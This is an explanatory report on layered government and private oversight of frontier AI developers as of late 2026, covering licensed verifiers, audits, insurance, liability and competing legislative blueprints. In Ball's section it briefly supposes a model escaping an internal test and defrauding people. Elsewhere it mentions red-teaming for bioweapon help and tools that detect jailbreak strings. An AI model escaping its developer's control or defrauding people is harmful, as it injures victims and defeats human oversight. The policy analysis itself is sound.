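# Layered Public and Private Oversight of Frontier AI Development

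## The parties who oversee frontier AI and the terms they use

In layered oversight of frontier AI, public and private bodies share the job of checking the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called frontier developers. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count as frontier developers. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

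The proposals divide oversight among five parties: government, licensed verifiers, auditors, industry bodies and insurers. Each can take a different action against a developer that behaves badly.

Government can make oversight compulsory, fine a company that refuses it, and order a company to stop. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Courts, which are also part of government, decide who pays after harm has happened.

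A licensed verifier is a private body that a government has authorised to assess AI models or their developers. American bills call it an independent verification organization (IVO). It can certify, with some legal effect, that a developer meets the required standard. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the idea, lists among the FRONTIER Act's strengths that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unsound.

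An auditor is an outsider who examines a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. Auditors read internal documents, question staff and write down what they find, but they cannot punish anyone. They see only what the developer chooses to show them, unless a law or contract gives them access.

Industry bodies are associations of developers that agree on common rules. One of them, the Frontier Model Forum, is writing a series of best practices, as Brundage notes in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*. The heaviest penalty such a body can impose is expulsion, which hurts a company only if membership provides something it values.

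An insurer can charge a careless developer more, write safety conditions into the policy, or refuse to cover the company. Brokers and insurers quoted in the Hindustan Times article *AI runs into its next big obstacle* think such conditions could put guardrails on developers and on the businesses that use their models. Insurers can influence only companies that want insurance or must have it.

One organisation can hold more than one of these powers. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual (an insurer owned by the companies it insures) that would also act as an industry body, enforcing safety standards and having members review one another's incidents.

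The five powers can be compared with what Brundage, an AI policy researcher, says oversight needs to work: standards that define what counts as safe enough, incentives to follow them, and evidence that developers do. An insurer can offer a cheaper policy as an incentive but has to get its evidence from elsewhere, while an auditor has the evidence but no incentive to offer. Gaps like these are much of the reason for layering oversight.

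### The technical deficit and the democratic deficit

Why not leave the whole job to government, or else to the engineers? Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, answer with two problems, one for each option. (Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark is at Anthropic, so one of the two has a stake in how the rules turn out.)

The first problem is called the technical deficit. Existing rules lack the technical detail needed to specify how a developer's system has to perform. This definition is narrower than the common shorthand, "governments don't understand AI", though missing knowledge is part of the cause. Legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly, and much of the science of measuring AI behaviour does not exist yet.

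Nobody has written standards for "robust" or "fair" AI that are as specific and measurable as those for toys. Under Canadian rules, a doll fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. The European Union's AI Act and the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both call for developers to identify, assess and reduce risks, but neither specifies how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

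Governments mostly hope that private standard-setting organisations will fill in the detail, as they have for other products. Hadfield and Clark call this a false hope. Their main example is ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A business that follows it must adopt a responsible-AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness, assess its impacts and keep records, but it decides for itself what fairness means in its product.

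If the standard-setters did write the numbers, the result would be a democratic deficit, in which private actors who answer to no electorate settle political trade-offs. Hadfield and Clark do not object to private standards as such. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, produced safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats and killing people. Those standards needed no vote, because everybody agreed that boilers should not explode. Bias in hiring software is more contested, because people disagree deeply about what discrimination is. ISO has published a report with statistical measures of bias, but societies otherwise deal with discrimination through legislation, regulators, judges and juries. Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public cannot read the standards freely. Hadfield and Clark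 paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

People also disagree about catastrophic risk when they have to say how much risk is worth running for how much benefit, even though nobody wants a model to help someone make a nerve agent, just as nobody wants a boiler to explode. The FRONTIER Act's test requires this judgment. In Trahan's summary, a developer has done enough when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can estimate parts of that comparison but has no special authority to say what the benefits are worth.

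The technical deficit may be the easier of the two to close, at least on paper. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a generative AI model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. They add that nobody yet knows how the standard affects the quality and cost of the systems. A government can set a threshold quickly, but finding out whether a model that meets it is any safer takes research, which they want private money to pay for. They therefore propose a regulatory market, in which government sets the required outcomes and developers must buy oversight from competing licensed private regulators.

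### Rules, liability and insurance

Law can act on a dangerous activity before or after it causes harm. A health inspector who closes a restaurant because its refrigerator has failed is applying a rule before any customer falls ill. If a customer does fall ill and sues, the restaurant faces liability, the legal duty to pay for harm already done. Liability has the advantage that nobody needs to foresee the exact failure. Its weakness is that it works through the fear of having to pay, and some harms are too large for any payment to make good.

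The two main versions of liability are negligence and strict liability. If a dog bites a visitor, under negligence the visitor has to prove that the owner was careless, perhaps by leaving the gate open. Under strict liability, the owner pays even if the gate was shut and the dog dug its way out. The choice matters for AI because a court in a negligence case must decide what reasonable care would have looked like, and such a young field has little settled practice to compare with. Common rules from an industry body can therefore influence a court's decision even if no law requires anyone to follow them. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care, but careful developers have to pay as well.

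Insurance moves the cost of a loss to someone else, and house insurance illustrates the main terms. A homeowner pays a premium of, say, $2,000 a year. If the house burns down, the insurer pays up to the policy limit, say $400,000, and the owner bears any loss above it. If the policy does not cover floods, that is an exclusion. A wildfire could destroy a thousand insured houses in one night, so the insurer buys its own insurance, called reinsurance, from a larger company. AI carries a similar risk because thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, and a single fault could affect all of them at once.

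All of these terms already have counterparts in the AI market. The Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, a reinsurer, sells cover for errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes a standard exclusion that insurers can add to a business's general liability policy. It removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, so a firm may not have the cover it thought it had.

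Insurance can also make people careless. Someone whose bicycle is insured for its full value may stop using a second lock. Economists use the term moral hazard for this drop in care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers fight it by leaving part of the loss with the customer, requiring the second lock, or charging less to customers who use one. They can do the same with AI developers only if they can tell careful developers from careless ones.

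The judgment-proof problem arises when the person at fault cannot pay the damages. If a driver with no insurance and $3,000 in savings causes a $300,000 injury, a court can award the full amount, but the victim will collect very little of it. Because the driver knows she can lose at most $3,000, the threat of a lawsuit gives her too little reason to drive carefully.

The same arithmetic applies to companies. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $2 trillion, or $2 billion. But the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million. If it considers only money, it will spend no more than $100 million to remove a risk whose expected harm is twenty times as large. The Hindustan Times notes that the largest developers could pay many claims with their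 own money. The problem arises in rare disasters that cause more harm than the company is worth, which are also the cases that worry people most about frontier AI.

Drivers are usually required to carry insurance so that somebody can always pay for the harm they cause. This reintroduces moral hazard, because the insurer now bears the loss instead of the driver. Any scheme that uses insurance to make developers safer has to address moral hazard and the risk that developers can't pay at once.

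### Testing a model, auditing a company, certifying compliance

Much of the argument about outside checks on AI goes wrong because people use "audit" for three different activities. Restaurants again illustrate the difference. A laboratory can test a plate of food for bacteria, an inspector can review the kitchen's cleaning records and watch whether the cooks wash their hands, and the city can post a grade in the window.

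Testing a model means giving it questions or tasks and measuring what it does, for example how often it helps with a request it should refuse. The result holds for one version of the model under the conditions of the test. The tester learns little from it about how the company guards the model against theft or what its staff do with unreleased models.

An audit checks whether the company developing a model does what it claims or what a standard requires, largely by examining records and people's habits. Brundage describes outside assessments as ranging in depth from probing a model through the same interface customers use to full audits of training data, internal documents and other material the public never sees. A developer that says an outside party has "assessed" its model could mean anything in that range.

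In certification, someone with the authority to do so declares that a developer meets a standard. This has consequences, such as permission to sell or protection in court. The certifier may rely on tests, an audit or both, but it always needs a standard, so the technical deficit affects certification most. If a model gave dangerous help in 3% of attempts, a tester can report that rate without knowing whether it is acceptable, but a certifier has to know.

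The activities can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same developer. A company can pass an audit of whether it followed its own safety plan even if the plan is poor. Advocates of licensed verifiers emphasize this point. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom argues that verification is an independent crash test of the product, not an audit of whether a laboratory kept its word. The comparison is helpful but narrower than the FRONTIER Act, under which the verifier would examine the company as well as the product. According to Trahan's summary, the verifier would continuously assess a developer's governance, risk monitoring and safety measures, while a separate auditor would check each year whether the developer had complied with its duties.

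### Where things stand in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has passed nothing comparable. The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that the bill's text was still changing. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers do not yet agree on what a final law should contain. The main common commitment at the national level is therefore the voluntary accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September.

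Insurance for the largest harms is scarce. In the registration statement for its stock offering, quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident might cause a loss too large for any single insurer, and possibly for the whole industry, to cover.

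## Deciding what government must do itself

If an AI disaster could cost more than any developer or insurer can pay, someone has to be able to stop the developer before it happens, and only government can do that by force. The system's designers still have to decide separately who should test the models, who should read the company's records, and who should license the people who do either.

### Five questions to ask about each task

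Splitting a task into stages makes it easier to decide which parts government must do itself. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, divides an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Different people can handle different stages. For example, a court can order a blood test, a private laboratory can run it, and a judge can then decide what the result means for the case.

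The designer can then ask five questions about each stage:

1. Coercion: does someone have to force a developer to cooperate or stop?
2. Secrecy: does the work use state secrets, or produce information that would help an attacker?
3. Expertise: how many people can do the work, and who could hire them?
4. Scale: how often does someone have to do it?
5. Independence: would the people doing the work lose money by giving an unwelcome answer?

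If a task needs coercion, government has to hold the power, though others can do the work that the power makes possible. If a task needs secrecy, government staff or outsiders with security clearance should do it. Expertise, scale and independence are matters of degree, and they often conflict. For example, a private market can usually grow faster than a public agency, but its auditors may be lenient with the companies that hire them.

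| Task | Coercion | Secrecy | Scarce expertise | Scale | Independence | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Yes | Little | Some | Small | Essential | Government |
| Classified testing | To get access | Yes | Yes | Small | Essential | Government, or outsiders it has cleared |
| Other model evaluation | To get access | Some | Yes | Growing | Essential if a result can stop a release | Government for in-depth tests of severe risks, private firms for routine tests |
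| Audits of governance and security | To get access | Some, mostly in security | Less | Larger | Important | Private auditors under public supervision |
| Licensing verifiers | Yes | Little | Some | Small | Essential | Government |
| Emergency orders | Yes | Sometimes | Some | Rare | Essential | Government, with review by a court |
| Punishment | Yes | Little | Some | Small | Essential | Government and courts |

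Setting a limit on acceptable risk counts as coercive because the limit binds people who never agreed to run the risk. A private body that set this limit would create the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark warn about.

Classified testing is easier to assign to government. A good test of whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent concentrates on the steps where amateurs usually fail, and a list of those steps would help those amateurs. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's blueprint for a federal law, lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the government resources that no private company can replicate.

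These things can exist somewhere in government without being available for use in a test. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements between agencies do not yet exist in usable form. She thinks sharing the intelligence may be much harder than gathering it.

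### How other dangerous industries divide the work

The harder cases are ordinary model evaluations and audits of companies, where neither coercion nor secrecy gives a complete answer. Stein and colleagues looked for guidance in nine existing systems of oversight. These cover:

- the airworthiness of civil aircraft
- radio devices
- medical software
- the annual reports of public companies
- the risk of financial securities
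- large online platforms
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, at government contractors and in the power grid

The researchers scored each case on how uncertain its risks are, how badly outsiders could get hurt, how much it costs to check a company's claims, how sensitive the information is, and how concentrated the industry is. Some of the measures are crude. The researchers measured public concern by counting Google News results, and rarity of skill by salaries, such as $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst.

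Government does more of the auditing where these scores are high and a few companies dominate. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies collect evidence alongside plant staff, judge it themselves and also check the auditors. Private parties do most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, where there is far more to check, errors do less harm and finding them doesn't require extensive trials.

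The researchers derive a three-step decision from these cases. The first step is to ask whether the audit is critical. If it is, it needs a public body or a government-appointed auditor. A developer may choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. The second step is to ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary people, skills and access. A large volume of work that needs no sensitive information favours private firms. The last step is to pick the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

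For AI, how directly government should be involved in a test depends on how much of the model the tester has to see. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as a customer would. In a white-box test, the tester examines the model's internal workings, and gray-box tests fall in between. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in white-box and gray-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. They would leave standard black-box tests, along with most audits of governance and security, to private firms under public supervision. The exception is some security audits, which can expose information that would harm the public if it leaked.

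The nine cases show what governments do, but Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the systems reduced harm. They assumed that an auditing system works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the risk, so a country could copy the pattern and still get bad audits. Their history of how auditing work moved from public bodies to private auditors may be more useful. In aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and the life sciences, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information and wrote more standardised guidelines. Over time, private auditors could take over some of the work. That is a reason to begin with government testing even if the eventual aim is a private market for audits.

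### The public testing bodies that already exist

The United States could begin this way by building on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Department of Commerce that tests models before release in partnership with their developers. In June, OpenAI was still asking Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it clear legal powers. The executive order that President Trump signed that month calls for government access to models before release but leaves it voluntary (Quartz, 2026).

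Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand access or block a release. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the earliest date for these fines.

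American practice may be less voluntary than the executive order suggests. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If this is right, Congress has to decide whether to put an existing practice under published standards and court supervision.

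### What the 2026 proposals would let government do

OpenAI, Anthropic and ARI all want compulsory testing. They disagree about what should happen when a model does badly.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and skill to run one. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise instead of one gatekeeper.

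Khan accepts the value of not having a single government censor stand between a company and a release, but she objects that the arrangement fails in the worst cases. A developer that ignored CAISI's warning would face bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, but neither would undo a biological attack. The deadline makes this worse, because the busier CAISI gets, the more models are released unchecked. She suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension when it runs late. This would delay a release by weeks at most, and it seems clearly better than automatic permission.

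In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on testing frontier models. It would make testing mandatory and give the government legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Khan compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's approach to aircraft, since the government could also reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

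On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends partly on whether, when a model looks wrong, developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". He also proposes principles for legislation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that these would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, to disclose serious incidents publicly, and to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days.

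Amodei leaves open who should do the testing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him asking for mandatory testing by "government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". Congress could satisfy that wording with two very different systems, a large public laboratory or an agency that only licenses outside testers. Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside the companies with the kind of access an employee has.

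ARI does choose. Its blueprint separates two questions that an examiner might ask about a developer's safety plan. One is whether the developer follows the plan, which ARI would eventually let private verifiers check. The other is whether the plan is good enough, which government would always decide for itself. The work would shift to private verifiers in three phases:

1. Government does all the examinations.
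2. Government and one accredited verifier, chosen by the developer, each examine the developer in every area of risk.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine the developer in each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

An area would move to the next phase only after an official certified, against fixed criteria, that enough private capacity existed. Government would still conduct some examinations in every area during all three phases, and only government could punish a developer. It could also order a developer to halt immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits reduce the damage from a mistaken or politically motivated order. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act has to strike a similar balance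 between acting quickly and guarding against such orders.

The proposals also differ on when checks should happen. OpenAI would tie the CAISI evaluation to public release and have certified outsiders periodically assess models used inside the company. ARI would apply its standards and examinations to internal use as well. A test just before public release would come too late to prevent any harm a model does while only its developer is using it.

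The proposals also disagree about state law. OpenAI wants Congress to displace state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan worries that Congress would displace them first, because that takes one sentence of legislation, while developing testing methods takes years. California's law would then lose its effect before anything replaced it. In June, Anthropic wanted state rules to remain unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal, Quartz reported. Amodei still opposes broad preemption, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's commentary on Amodei's November principles. ARI would let compliance with a federal rule satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

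OpenAI says liability law should preserve accountability for severe harms and offer no blanket safe harbours. Under ARI's stricter proposal, passing an examination would never give a developer immunity or even a presumption in its favour. Khan finds OpenAI's version too vague to use because it doesn't specify what standard of care a court should apply or whether following the rules would count as evidence of care.

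Two of these proposals come from companies that government would be testing, so we should ask what they gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei said in November that voluntary action won't be enough. But compulsory rules can also benefit a company that is ahead. Khan warns that the cost of audits and evaluations could hold back any startup trying to reach the frontier. The companies' interest in such rules doesn't make a power to block models a bad idea, but it does mean that someone other than the developers should set the threshold and decide who pays.

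*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a way to look past motives. It analyzes five earlier proposals: OpenAI's 2023 safety approach, a plan from three advocacy groups, an academic paper, California's failed bill SB 1047 and a congressional framework. It breaks each one down by why to govern, what to govern, who should govern and how, then examines what must be true for the parts to work together. For example, a proposal that puts an agency in charge of testing assumes that the agency can test.

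Narayanan and colleagues sorted the assumptions by asking which risks matter and who should have primary oversight, who else can play a part, and whether the proposed tools would work. Most of the five proposals depended on skilled people and established processes, but they differed on which techniques reduce risk best. Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to work on the shared assumptions first, since that helps whichever proposal is adopted. Five proposals can't represent a whole field, and the method leaves out timing, which is central to Khan's complaint about OpenAI. Still, the method works on the newer blueprints. OpenAI's requires CAISI to hire evaluators before testing can become mandatory, and ARI's requires government examiners from the first day.

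### Can a public regulator hire enough people?

The case for a single public regulator starts with the small number of frontier laboratories, which Khan puts at roughly five. Governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too many products to check themselves, and five companies are not too many. She thinks government assessment could be faster to set up than a certified private market and easier to keep independent. It would also keep the work close to the classified data.

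The objection to government doing this work itself is that it can't hire the right people or change its rules fast enough. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing. They scaled the staffing of public bodies in their nine cases to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. They call the estimate rough and acknowledge that demand for audits may not grow in line with an industry's size.

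Estimating from the staff each test needs gives a similar answer. Stein and colleagues assume that some tests need up to a dozen people for a single threat. ARI lists five areas of risk, from chemical and biological weapons to loss of control. With a team of 12 for each area at each of five developers, the regulator would need 5 × 5 × 12 = 300 people. If the same teams moved from one developer to the next, it would need only 60, but they would fall behind whenever several companies released models at once. Neither figure includes people to inspect company records or supervise private verifiers.

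A staff of this size is not large for a government, but these people are expensive. Khan reports that a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Divided among 300 people, that is about $333,000 each, which has to cover salary, overheads and secure computers. She expects scarce staff to strain the budget more than ordinary computing does, since running a model costs much less than training one. The special hiring powers OpenAI suggests would bring people in faster but would not close the pay gap with industry. Many recruits would also have to come from the developers they would be testing, so the agency would need rules on conflicts of interest and on when staff could return to those companies.

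Some evidence suggests that government can build technical teams. More than 70% of the members of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) audit teams are technical specialists, according to Stein and colleagues. The FDA example is encouraging but limited, because AI developers can probably outbid the government for specialists by more than medical device makers can.

The worry about slow rules has better support. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Agencies generally have to consult the public and give reasons before they change binding rules, which takes time but also makes it harder for a company to privately obtain the rules it wants. Handing examinations to private verifiers would not remove the delay, because government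 would still have to define what the verifiers should look for.

Private verifiers face the same hiring problem. Khan says that a pool of qualified frontier AI auditors does not meaningfully exist, so private verifiers would have to recruit from the same few people. They could pay more, but they would still need a government competent enough to supervise them. The evidence therefore favours a public regulator that starts with in-depth tests of severe risks at a handful of developers. The evidence is weaker for giving CAISI every job at once. Khan warns that new agencies often disappoint when they have to build several unfamiliar functions at the same time.

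ARI expects that as developers, models and areas of risk multiply, there will be too much work for government to handle before the work becomes too difficult for it. ARI would then bring in private verifiers but have government permanently keep a share of the examinations. A regulator that still conducts some examinations can repeat a verifier's test to see whether it gets the same result.

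## Licensing private verifiers

A government that delegates examinations to private verifiers must decide who qualifies, who pays them and what would make them lose their licence. Hadfield and Clark's answer is a regulatory market in which every developer must buy oversight. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, would let developers volunteer for oversight and give them legal protection in return. Under either plan, government must be able to tell a good verifier from a bad one, which is very hard for catastrophic risks.

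### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark use the term "private regulator" because their licensed bodies would do more than verify. They could write detailed rules for their customers, build tools to monitor them and fine them. The market would work like this:

1. Government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public confident that the roads are safe.
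2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Government licenses several of them.
3. Government requires every developer to sign a contract with a licensed regulator and pay for its services.
4. Government measures the results, for instance by checking random samples or by attacking systems that a regulator has passed.
5. If a regulator does badly, government suspends, restricts or revokes its licence.

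Developers can switch between private regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they can't compete on leniency, because every licence requires the same outcome, but this depends on how well the government measures results. If it measures them badly, a regulator can most easily win customers by checking less.

Hadfield and Clark want a market because they think overseeing AI will require new technology, such as software that searches for strings of characters that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. They expect private investors to fund such tools if someone can sell them, and they doubt that government engineers would invent them. A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries, so a developer might satisfy all of those countries through one regulator even if their requirements differed.

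*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, February 2026) presents regulatory markets alongside registration schemes for frontier models and autonomous agents. A register of models would help a regulatory market, because government can't make a developer buy oversight if it doesn't know the developer exists.

The worked example in Hadfield and Clark's 2026 article is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see whether it will do something harmful, in this case help someone make biological weapons. Government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would then decide which companies to license. A company's work would have to justify "high confidence" that attackers who don't work for a state couldn't use the model to get better at producing dangerous toxins. The experts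 would decide what counts as high confidence, re-examine the companies often at first, and add specific measurements over time.

The original example, commercial drones, was easier to judge. It appeared in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), a version of the proposal that first circulated in December 2019. Attackers can fool image-recognition models, for instance by altering a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model becomes almost certain it shows a gibbon. Private regulators would check how well drones resisted such attacks, and government could judge the regulators partly by how often attacks succeeded. The new example relies on expert judgment because nobody can judge a red-teaming company by counting biological attacks.

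The earlier paper also suggested that a group of companies could initially authorise regulators in place of government, until a public agency took over. In the new example, government runs the scheme from the start.

### Ball's opt-in version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows heavily from regulatory markets but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish technical standards for safety and security. A developer could ask one of these bodies to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care, and the body would audit the developer every year. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over harm rather than broken contracts) when a user misused its model and hurt someone. The developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of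 a model, for example if the model escaped from an internal test and defrauded people.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI developers need similar protection because otherwise juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, one odd case at a time. The comparison is weak in that a developer can train its model to refuse to help with fraud, whereas a phone company can't easily stop fraud without listening to calls. Ball also notes that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Under his scheme, AI developers would get the protection with much lighter regulation.

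Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, though he gives the views as his own. He sets out much of the general case for IVOs. He expects private bodies to write and enforce rules more cheaply than an agency could, and to know more about what happens inside the companies. They could also specialise, with a separate verifier for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A certificate might also help a developer sell to cautious businesses such as banks.

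The obvious worry is a race to the bottom, in which developers flock to the most lenient verifier. Ball proposes several safeguards:

- The commission periodically audits verifiers and decides whether to renew their licences.
- It can revoke the licence of a negligent verifier, such as one that ignores a developer's breaches. Every developer that the verifier certified then loses its legal protection.
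- A verifier can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks the standards.
- A developer that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent has no protection, whatever its certificate says.
- Rules on independence could make verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keep people who recently worked for developers off verifiers' boards, and cap the proportion of staff with industry experience.

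The shared loss of protection is the most original of these. Suppose three developers use a verifier known to be lax and one of them causes a disaster. If the commission revokes the verifier's licence, the other two also lose their protection, so all three have a reason to avoid lax verifiers. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and intends it to be one, so that the commission revokes licences only for serious misconduct.

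But the penalty may be too sweeping to use. If those three developers made most of the country's frontier AI, the commission would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Clark and Hadfield describe how American financial regulators faced a similar problem with credit rating agencies, the private companies that grade the safety of bonds. So many rules came to depend on the agencies' ratings that nobody believed a threat to withdraw an agency's approved status.

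Ball's incentive is also weakest for the largest harms, because of the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier example, the developer's expected loss was $100 million, a twentieth of the expected harm, so protection from that lawsuit is worth at most $100 million to it. If certification cost $300 million, a company that considered only money would not seek it for that protection alone. Protection from smaller, more frequent claims would make certification more valuable, as would any extra sales it brought.

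### What the designer has to choose

The two proposals differ on most of the choices that a designer has to make.

| Choice | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| What is the standard? | Outcomes that government sets | Standards that each verifier publishes |
| How many verifiers? | Several, perhaps with a cap on market share | Several, with no fixed limit |
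| What does the developer receive? | Permission to operate | Protection from tort claims over users' misuse |
| What costs a verifier its licence? | Failing to achieve the outcomes | Negligence or misconduct |

A compulsory scheme covers careless developers, which have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary one. A voluntary scheme is easier to get through a legislature, and it shows whether developers think the bargain is worth joining. Ball likes that his scheme would have to compete with ordinary liability law. That is a sensible experiment when a failed bargain hurts only the parties to it. The case for compulsion is stronger when failure could lead to a catastrophe, because that would hurt people who never had a say.

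Government can set the outcome verifiers must achieve or the process they must follow. If it sets only the outcome, verifiers are free to find better ways of achieving it. A process standard might require them to attempt 1,000 attacks on a model before release. Government can check quickly whether they did, but they may follow the standard perfectly and still miss a danger it doesn't cover. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2015 inquiry into the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft manufacturers, which found that inspectors concentrated on checklists and minor paperwork errors instead of the systems most critical to safety.

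If government licenses several verifiers, they can try different methods, and government can shut one down while the others keep working. But they would have only about five frontier developers to share. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies could not support a competitive market. They also suggest that government may find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than a thousand AI companies, but that advantage disappears when there are as many regulators as companies.

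Licensing several verifiers doesn't guarantee competition. Clark and Hadfield give the example of England and Wales, which had nine approved regulators of legal services. A solicitor who wanted to switch to the barristers' regulator would have had to retrain as a barrister, so the regulators had little reason to improve. For AI, Clark and Hadfield suggest requiring a verifier to hand over its test sets and results when a developer leaves. Frontier AI may support only two or three verifiers. If the government kept its own examiners, as ARI recommends, they could take over temporarily when a verifier lost its licence.

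Permission to operate is the strongest incentive for developers to seek certification, and it leaves victims' right to sue intact. Full protection from lawsuits removes that right and reduces the developer's need for insurance. As compromises, Ball suggests protecting developers only for incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage, or having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. For catastrophic risk, the limit is the better compromise, because developers would stay liable for the largest harms.

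**Grounds for revoking a licence.** A government can revoke a verifier's licence for any bad outcome or only for negligence, a choice that resembles the one between strict liability and negligence. If it revokes licences for bad outcomes, it doesn't have to investigate who was at fault, but it will sometimes punish a careful verifier for bad luck. If it punishes only negligence, it has to work out what the verifier knew and what a competent one would have done.

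### Why paying verifiers for each catch can fail

Government may also want to pay verifiers, since good ones are expensive and developers have little reason to pay extra for a stricter examination. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory in *Both Eyes Open* to compare two ways of paying them. Under what they call bounty incentives, government pays a verifier only when it catches an unsafe developer. Under vigilant incentives, government pays every verifier by default and takes the money back if the verifier misses unsafe conduct it should have caught.

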